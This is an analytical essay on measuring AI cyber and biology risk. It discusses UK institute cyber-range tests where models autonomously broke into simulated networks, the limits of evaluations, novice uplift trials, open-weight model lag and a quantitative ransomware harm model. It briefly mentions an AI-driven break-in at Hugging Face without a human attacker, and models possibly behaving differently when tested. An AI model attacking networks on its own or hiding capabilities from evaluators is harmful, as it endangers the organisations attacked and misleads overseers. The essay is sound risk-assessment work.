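In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on The Last Ones and also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). The institute had meanwhile begun to build harder networks, and on 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

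| Simulated network | Results published | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: includes industrial control systems | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened, with no planted way in | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
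| | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy range imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute built it with input from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, and had experts review the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. They left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to discover their own route. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The median cost per success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

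The result surprised the people who built Zero Energy, who had designed it to stay difficult for some time. Models beat it the first time the institute used it. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said nobody had expected this until 2027. Thesis9 points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs, so it is misleading to compare the five months it took to build the network with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took to beat it, as much of the coverage did. Nobody has published how long a human team would need to pass the test.

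The test conditions matter at least as much as the score. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which makes sense for measuring capability, but the results therefore do not describe the public product. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security staff watching the network and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. These conditions all made the task easier, while the lack of internet access probably made it harder. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

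The results therefore do not establish whether, in a real attack, the models could have broken in from outside, avoided detection, kept their access for weeks or used it to do damage. The next version of the range will test each starting point on its own, to separate breaking in from moving around inside. In April, the institute had already identified the lack of defenders as a weakness and said that future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response.

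Irregular, an outside evaluator, found limits that the institute did not. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks and on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion tasks it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion is presumably the skill an attacker would need most against a network with defenders on duty. Irregular also found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

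This seems to conflict with the institute's view that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which depends on attacks against hardened targets. Both evaluators may well be right about the networks they built, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. A network can be hardened by the institute's standard without being fully hardened by Irregular's. The disagreement still matters because the definition of the Critical threshold uses the word.

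Some officials have drawn conclusions that go beyond the test results. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026), Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, judged that the latest models could, and probably would, break into some British companies' networks. He based this on the standard of security that the agency usually sees in companies. His conclusion is plausible, but it required information about the companies that no test of the model could supply.

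### Why success proves more than failure

A model that completes a task can clearly do it, but one that fails may have failed for many reasons. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. The institute likewise describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

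One example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, could exploit a common type of software flaw. In the original benchmark, it succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better way of organising its work, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer who had relied on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

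More recent work suggests that this problem grows as models improve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They raised token budgets to between ten and a thousand times the usual level, let the models summarise their earlier work when their context windows filled, and allowed repeated submissions. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets. A test with a fixed, modest budget can therefore miss much of the difference between model generations. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

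McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computing effort instead of a single score. The top of the curve indicates what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the bottom indicates what someone with little money could. If a model fails and its score levels off long before it reaches its computing limit, the failure is better evidence of a real limit on its ability than if the score is still climbing. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a cap on the number of turns or a poor method of summarising can also flatten the curve.

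Evaluators can also miss a capability by chance. By the formula above, a model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and they will then record a score of zero. An attacker who made 50 attempts with the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Even a reliable failure can be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The Decoder notes that a failure on a range can't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

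Failing to find a dangerous capability can still be informative. If the concern is misuse by people, evaluators only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do. They can work with a version that has no safety training and train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only a monitored service. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failure could be reassuring in these circumstances, though they doubt that evaluations in 2024 were thorough enough. The evaluators' advantage is smaller against a state intelligence agency. It disappears if the weights are stolen or published, because attackers can then do everything the evaluators did and keep trying for years.

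A developer who treats a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety must assume that its evaluators considered every relevant threat, that any model able to do the real task could also do the stand-in task used in the test, and that the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. A model's success on a test needs much less supporting argument, because it shows that the capability exists. The remaining doubt is about how well the capability carries over to real targets.

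### A score without a unit

A seismometer measures the motion of the ground in physical units. From such records, seismologists calculate an earthquake's seismic moment:

*M*₀ = *μ* × *A* × *D*

Here *μ* is the stiffness of the rock, *A* is the area of fault that slipped, and *D* is the average distance it slipped. The magnitude is this quantity on a logarithmic scale:

*M*w = ⅔ (log₁₀ *M*₀ − 9.1)

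with *M*₀ in newton-metres. One unit of magnitude means the same thing in Chile as in Japan. The area and the slip also help to determine how far the sea floor moves, and so how much water it lifts. Magnitude alone does not determine the height of the wave, as Kamchatka showed, but forecasters know which other quantities they need, and they have equations that connect all of them to the wave.

A capability score has no such connection to harm. Nobody can convert 3 successes out of 10 on The Last Ones and 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy to a common scale. The institute describes Zero Energy as significantly harder but, as Thesis9 reports, cannot say precisely how much harder. Perfect scores also don't distinguish between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, so only the cost and speed of those runs indicated that one was better.

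The 20 hours of human work in The Last Ones is a rough but useful measure of difficulty. The $168 median cost on Zero Energy is a similar measure of how cheaply someone could repeat the attack, which affects how many people could afford to try. Neither figure measures danger. An expert might need 20 hours to take over the network of either a hospital or a furniture company, but the attack on the hospital could do much more harm.

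The expected-harm formula from the first section includes the number of attackers, the increase in each attacker's chance of success, and the average loss. The Zero Energy results give none of these. The increase is the difference between attackers' success rates with and without the model, but the institute measured only how often the model succeeded on a network without defenders. Researchers use uplift trials to try to measure how often the same attackers would succeed without the model.

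*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on safety standards from older industries, which define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A risk analysis is supposed to estimate both. A capability evaluation gathers information for that analysis but does not complete it. The paper lists gathering information and estimating likelihood and severity as separate tasks, with open problems in each.

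Some of the difficulty arises before anyone runs a test. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect it to. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Without such a list, they have no specific attacker or victim from which to estimate a loss. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that lack a scientific answer from those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. The lack of a unit for measuring danger seems to belong to the first group. The failure to list misuse scenarios looks more like the second, and developers could fix it now.

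### The case for acting on capability alone

There is a good argument for acting when a model reaches a capability threshold, without waiting for an estimate of harm. The developer can observe a capability before release, when it can still add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model to itself. Evidence of harm comes only after people have used the model, and if the weights are public by then, nobody can withdraw them. Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise sceptical of evaluations, say that evaluations can mark the latest point at which a developer must act.

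A test shows the least a model can do, so passing a dangerous-capability test is more trustworthy evidence than failing one. A rule that adds safeguards when a model passes therefore has a stronger basis than a rule that allows release when it fails. Most safety frameworks include both rules, so the same threshold can be a good basis for adding safeguards but a poor one for concluding that a model is safe to release.

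Tsunami centres also act on the source event. The regional centre in Kamchatka was right to do so even though its first estimate of the magnitude was poor, because the people nearest to the source could not have waited for a better estimate.

Even acting before release may be too late if the model can cause harm while the developer is still testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Developers therefore also look for *precursor capabilities*, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee that the precursor will appear first, or that the gap will be long enough to be useful. The 2026 results support both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, nearly completed The Last Ones and scored 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, which were both precursors. But it never solved Zero Energy, and a developer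 that took this as a sign of a comfortable margin would have had only about two months before the September release of GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in every completed run.

Critics of capability thresholds argue that the thresholds flag models that turn out to do little harm. The research group Epoch AI reports that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview made this argument, noting that GPT-5.5 matched that model on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it does not settle much about the threshold, because attackers may need months to use a new tool, and safeguards or faster repairs may have prevented some of the harm.

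The harm from triggering a capability threshold needlessly depends mostly on the response. If the developer stops development, a mistaken trigger could delay useful work for months, including the work of defenders who would use the model to find and fix flaws. Closer monitoring and vetting of users does much less harm, so it makes sense to accept more mistakes when that is the response. OpenAI chose closer monitoring and vetting for Astra.

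The objection that thresholds overlook harms nobody tested for is harder to answer. A threshold for cyberattacks cannot trigger on a danger that the people who wrote it never imagined, and a perfect score on every existing test would not reveal the omission. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might find biological threats that no human expert had considered. The harm may also come from models that no threshold would stop. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers. The NCSC also says that the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses.

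Lowering the thresholds would catch some of those cheaper models, but also a great many harmless ones. It would not help detect threats that evaluators haven't imagined. The volcanic collapse at Anak Krakatau posed a similar problem, because it caused a tsunami without the large earthquake that the warning system was built to detect. If evaluators published the list of threats they considered, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, outsiders could at least look for missing ones before the model's release.

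## What decides whether a detected capability causes harm

Suppose an evaluation shows that a new model can break into company networks. A small-town clinic would lose its records as a result only if someone who wants to attack it gets hold of the model, gains an ability they lacked, completes the steps the model can't do, and breaks in before the clinic's staff fix the flaw the attack exploits.

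### Access, and how long it stays limited

A new capability usually appears first in a closed model, where the developer can still monitor users and block them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating the time before the capability becomes widely available as an *adaptation buffer*, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

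Toner argues that the cost of matching any fixed level of AI performance falls fast, even though the best model costs more to train each year. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep a fixed capability away from everyone would have to watch more people and machines every year, with less and less success. Toner would rather delay the spread a little and use the time to prepare. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Better forecasting also gives defenders more time, because they can start preparing for a capability before any model has it.

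One way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the public release of the weights of an open model that matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind the closed model Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

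The gap was 93 days on that date, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The buffer for a particular level of ability ends when the weights are released, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro it lasted only 64 days. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at launch.

Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and separates benchmarks with public data from those with private data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, estimate the lag for hacking alone.

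| Source | What it compares | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

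The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work. If so, 64 days may be too pessimistic an estimate of the lag. For hacking, four to seven months seems more reasonable for planning, though AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) fits the shorter range, because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, about five months after the closed model it matched.

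The adaptation buffer gives people time to prepare, as a tsunami's ocean crossing does, but no formula gives its length. A tsunami centre can calculate a wave's travel time as soon as it knows where the earthquake was. In water 4,000 metres deep, a wave travels at about 700 kilometres an hour and reaches a coast 5,000 kilometres away in about seven hours. The buffer ends when a company decides to publish a sufficiently capable model, or earlier if someone steals the weights. In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

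The start of the buffer is uncertain too. Raschka's figures leave out unreleased models, so a developer may know about a capability well before the public lag begins. That extra time helps outside defenders only if the developer tells them about the capability. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra gave defenders 27 days' notice before the model's release.

The buffer can also end without a new release. Toner points out that someone may find a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on one set of software flaws came from better tools and organisation, with no change to the model. A similar discovery for an open-weight model would improve every copy people had already downloaded.

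### Who wants to attack

Access matters only if someone wants to misuse the model. Toner assumes that so many people do that some will certainly try. This is plainly true of cybercrime, but much harder to judge for biological weapons because there have been few past attempts to estimate from.

Criminals may not use the capability that worries evaluators most. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) argues that opportunistic attackers want easy money and avoid extra work. In September he saw some evidence that they used AI to improve fraudulent emails and copy websites, but no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. His best guess was that they were still making enough money from flaws several years old. If he is right, ordinary criminals could make little use of a model's ability to find new flaws until defenders have fixed the old ones.

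Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack on its own, so the number of attackers depends partly on the capability and its price. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on its simulated company network, The Last Ones, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6. *N* and Δ*p* in the expected-harm formula can therefore rise together, and an estimate that holds the number of attackers fixed will then be too low.

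### How much the model adds: a trial with 153 novices

Uplift is difficult to infer from a model's test scores, because a person has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence for laboratory biology, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

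The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human help. Their tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The developers' safety filters were off, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

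Only four people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With a 6.6% baseline, that range covers effects from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Even this unusually large trial could not establish whether Δ*p* was positive.

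The other results lean towards a modest benefit. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

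Low success rates in both groups made the main result uninformative. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Biology experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were too high for each group and far too high for the difference between the groups. So people who knew a good deal about the models' abilities failed to predict how much the models would help in a laboratory.

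Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no model. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so some of their ability was lost in use even when no lab work was involved.

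*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial of written plans that found 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold from the weaker Sonnet 4. Participants in Active Site's laboratory also had access to both models, but the benefit there was much smaller. Evidently, a plan that scores well is not enough to enable a novice to complete the laboratory work.

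### Why the trial may understate uplift now

A common explanation for the Active Site result is that laboratory work requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model.

Some failures began with bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with choosing the right DNA pieces, but only 12 of them assembled the DNA correctly, which suggested that nearly four in five had failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success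 rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

The 29 participants were probably more careful than average, so better advice would not have given everyone a 41% chance. Even so, the reanalysis attributes part of the difficulty to the AI's advice rather than to participants' manual skill, and advice is where AI improves fastest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions.

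The strongest models available when the trial began included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last few weeks. The trial therefore did not cover any 2026 model, including Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also tested only beginners. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new abilities. A small gain for someone who can nearly do the work might matter more than a large gain for a novice who will still fail.

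Uplift also depends on what attackers could use before the new model arrived. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan how to reconstruct a virus more than Kimi K3, which was already available, did. The trial included no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with existing ones is the right way to judge what one more release adds, but it can hide a large total increase when developers repeat it for each release. If each of five releases raised an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before, none would look alarming, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.5.

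### Steps the model does not do, and targets it can reach

Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Physical work also remains slow for legitimate scientists. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

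These obstacles can change. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on tasks that involved automating laboratory work and evading the screening of DNA orders. Toner proposes building up screening, among other defences, during the buffer, so it would have to work against the same models that created the need for it.

Cyberattacks involve fewer physical steps, but finding a flaw is still only part of the work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before the update reaches users, and in the meantime anyone who studies a fix can work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

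In one case, an attacker could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it. Only visitors who had not yet received the update that fixes the flaw would be exposed. If Firefox delivered that update in, say, two days instead of ten, far fewer people would be exposed, even though the model would be just as capable.

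The clinic has less control over its exposure than a software company does. It may depend on a supplier for updates and be unable to switch off a system its doctors are using.

### The dispute over "normal technology"

Many of these obstacles support the view of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that harm depends more on how people deploy AI and what defences they have than on what a model can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to cover even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world at the pace organisations learn to use it, which is usually much slower than the pace of invention.

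Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to distinguish misuse from ordinary use. A request for a persuasive email to an employee could come from a salesman or a thief. Training the model to refuse would stop the salesman but might not stop the thief, who can hide the purpose or split the job into innocent-looking pieces. They would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and employee training, which work whether the message was written by a person, a closed model or an open one.

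They also doubt that governments could contain the capability without unacceptable downsides. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that the controls were somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Software has no equivalent bottleneck. Toner reaches a similar conclusion, although she takes the possibility of catastrophic misuse more seriously than many opponents of strict controls do.

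Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology would be weakened by evidence that people can turn a capability into harm without passing through the slow stages they describe. Better test scores alone do not refute it. The thesis also doesn't depend on models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that readers won over by the weak reception of GPT-5 may have misunderstood the thesis.

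Critics think this is already happening. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and on making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Critics worry more specifically that fast diffusion and autonomous agents remove the obstacles that slow attackers down. An attacker can download an open-weight model on the day of its release without retraining staff or asking a compliance department. An agent that plans and carries out a long attack replaces people the attacker would otherwise have to recruit. The July break-in at Hugging Face did not require a human who wanted to attack the company.

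Slow adoption by organisations may make cyberattacks worse, because it slows defenders more than criminals. Henry Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor's account seems strongest for harms that need a laboratory, supplies and months of practice, and weaker for those that need only a computer and a target with old software.

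Lambert's experience shows how hard it is to tell quickly whether a capability will cause harm. Earlier in October he wrote that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview, and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By 30 October, after a rush of serious software flaws, he still largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. As with GPT-5.5, a month with little visible change may only mean that attackers are still learning to use the model.

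### Preparing society for a capability that will spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) offers a way to act without first resolving this dispute. It distinguishes measures that change which capabilities exist or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. It calls the second kind *adaptation* and presents it as a complement to controls on AI models.

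Adaptation can work at three points. For the clinic, avoidance means making an attack less likely, for example by prosecuting ransomware gangs. Defence means stopping an attempted attack from getting through, by repairing the software or separating the records from the rest of the network. Remedy means limiting the damage from a successful attack, with offline copies of the records and a plan for treating patients without computers. Coastal towns similarly build sea walls, move schools uphill and keep emergency supplies.

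Bernardi and colleagues use *resilience* to mean the capacity to adapt, which is broader than having the right defence in place today. A town with a sea wall has adapted to waves of a certain height, but resilience also requires it to measure new risks, decide what to do about them and then do it. Resilience is useful against AI risks because nobody knows which capability will come next. Offline records, for instance, would help the clinic after an attack by any model, or after a fire.

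Society may not have enough time to adapt. Toner doubts it would cope well if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic disruption and the possible loss of control over AI systems. She also thinks adaptation is a less promising answer to AI systems that act against human wishes than to criminals with better tools, because people have long experience with criminals. If a defence takes two years to build and the buffer lasts six months, work has to begin 18 months before the capability appears, based on a forecast.

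### Three features that a wave lacks

A developer decides whether to release a model and can also change it first. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and AISI still found the model comparable to a leading closed model from June. The developer's control over release also complicates forecasting, because a forecast of severe harm may lead the developer to hold back the model and so prevent the harm.

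**Attackers and defenders both adapt.** Attackers can pick the worst-protected target. Defenders repair flaws, but in open-source software attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw was, as the Firefox tests demonstrated. Even a forecaster who knew every model's exact capabilities would have to predict how each side will react to the other. Past rates of harm are a poor guide once one side has changed its methods.

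A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that wrote the software. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit and argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

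Much depends on who gets the model first and who can act on what it finds. If software companies get it six months before attackers and repair the flaws it finds, the capability could reduce the total number of successful attacks. If everyone gets it at once, the clinic gains little from a long list of flaws it has no staff to repair. A high score on a hacking test is therefore not enough to predict whether harm will rise or fall.

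## Estimating the size of AI harm with numbers

To put a number on AI harm, a forecaster has to estimate every step between the model and the victim, including steps that nobody has measured. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models to estimate risk, describes cybercrime as one of the areas where this work is most advanced. Criminals attacked companies long before they had AI, so a modeller can start from what they already do.

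### A model of ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's fraudulent invoice to espionage by a leading state. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. For each kind of attack they estimated four quantities and multiplied them:

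expected harm in a year = attacking groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

This resembles the expected-harm formula in the first section, except that it gives the total harm. The extra harm from AI is the result with AI minus the result without it.

Their most fully documented scenario is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The first step is to estimate the harm without AI.

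| Input | Central estimate | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Counts of known ransomware criminals, narrowed by assumption |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time, past successes and the gang's need for income |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Ranges given step by step | Product of the chances of completing each step |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Surveys, and an assumption that 30% of victims pay |
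| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | A survey of companies |

Murray and colleagues reached their estimate of ten gangs by starting with about 700 criminals and groups who rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that roughly 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted files, and that 29% of the remaining gangs broke in through software flaws. That leaves about nine, which they rounded to ten.

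The chance of success is low because the gang has to complete every step. Murray and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of getting malicious code to run, then a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and then a 65% chance of spreading to the other machines. Several later steps bring the overall chance down to 6.4%. Multiplying everything gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

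Some inputs are little better than educated guesses. Gangs don't publish their failures, so the number of attempts had to be estimated indirectly. Three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400, and the model uses 200. There was one outside check. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as the gangs in the model, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The closeness of the two figures is reassuring, but the check could not reveal two errors that cancel out.

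### Adding AI

The harder step is working out how these numbers change when the gang has an AI model. No equation converts a test score into a number of gangs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, therefore relies on expert judgement for this step, as the nuclear industry does for some of its estimates.

The experts worked from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each input, such as the number of gangs or how often they succeed, the experts considered a series of increasingly difficult tasks and estimated what the value would be if each task were the hardest an AI model could do.

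Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten inputs at five levels of difficulty. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

This took so much effort that the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists, such as a malware analyst, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

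The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation so that the result would reflect the uncertainty in the experts' estimates. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a spread of possible annual losses.

With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's phishing fraud. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the October 2025 models appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average, so the shape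 of the ranges may explain part of the reduction.

Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. On probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the humans on average. On quantities such as the number of gangs, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the inputs are multiplied, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, calls simulated experts promising but cites evidence that they are unreliable in some respects.

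Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their model leaves out new defences and assumes that attackers have already got past the AI's safeguards, both of which raise the estimate. It also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimate.

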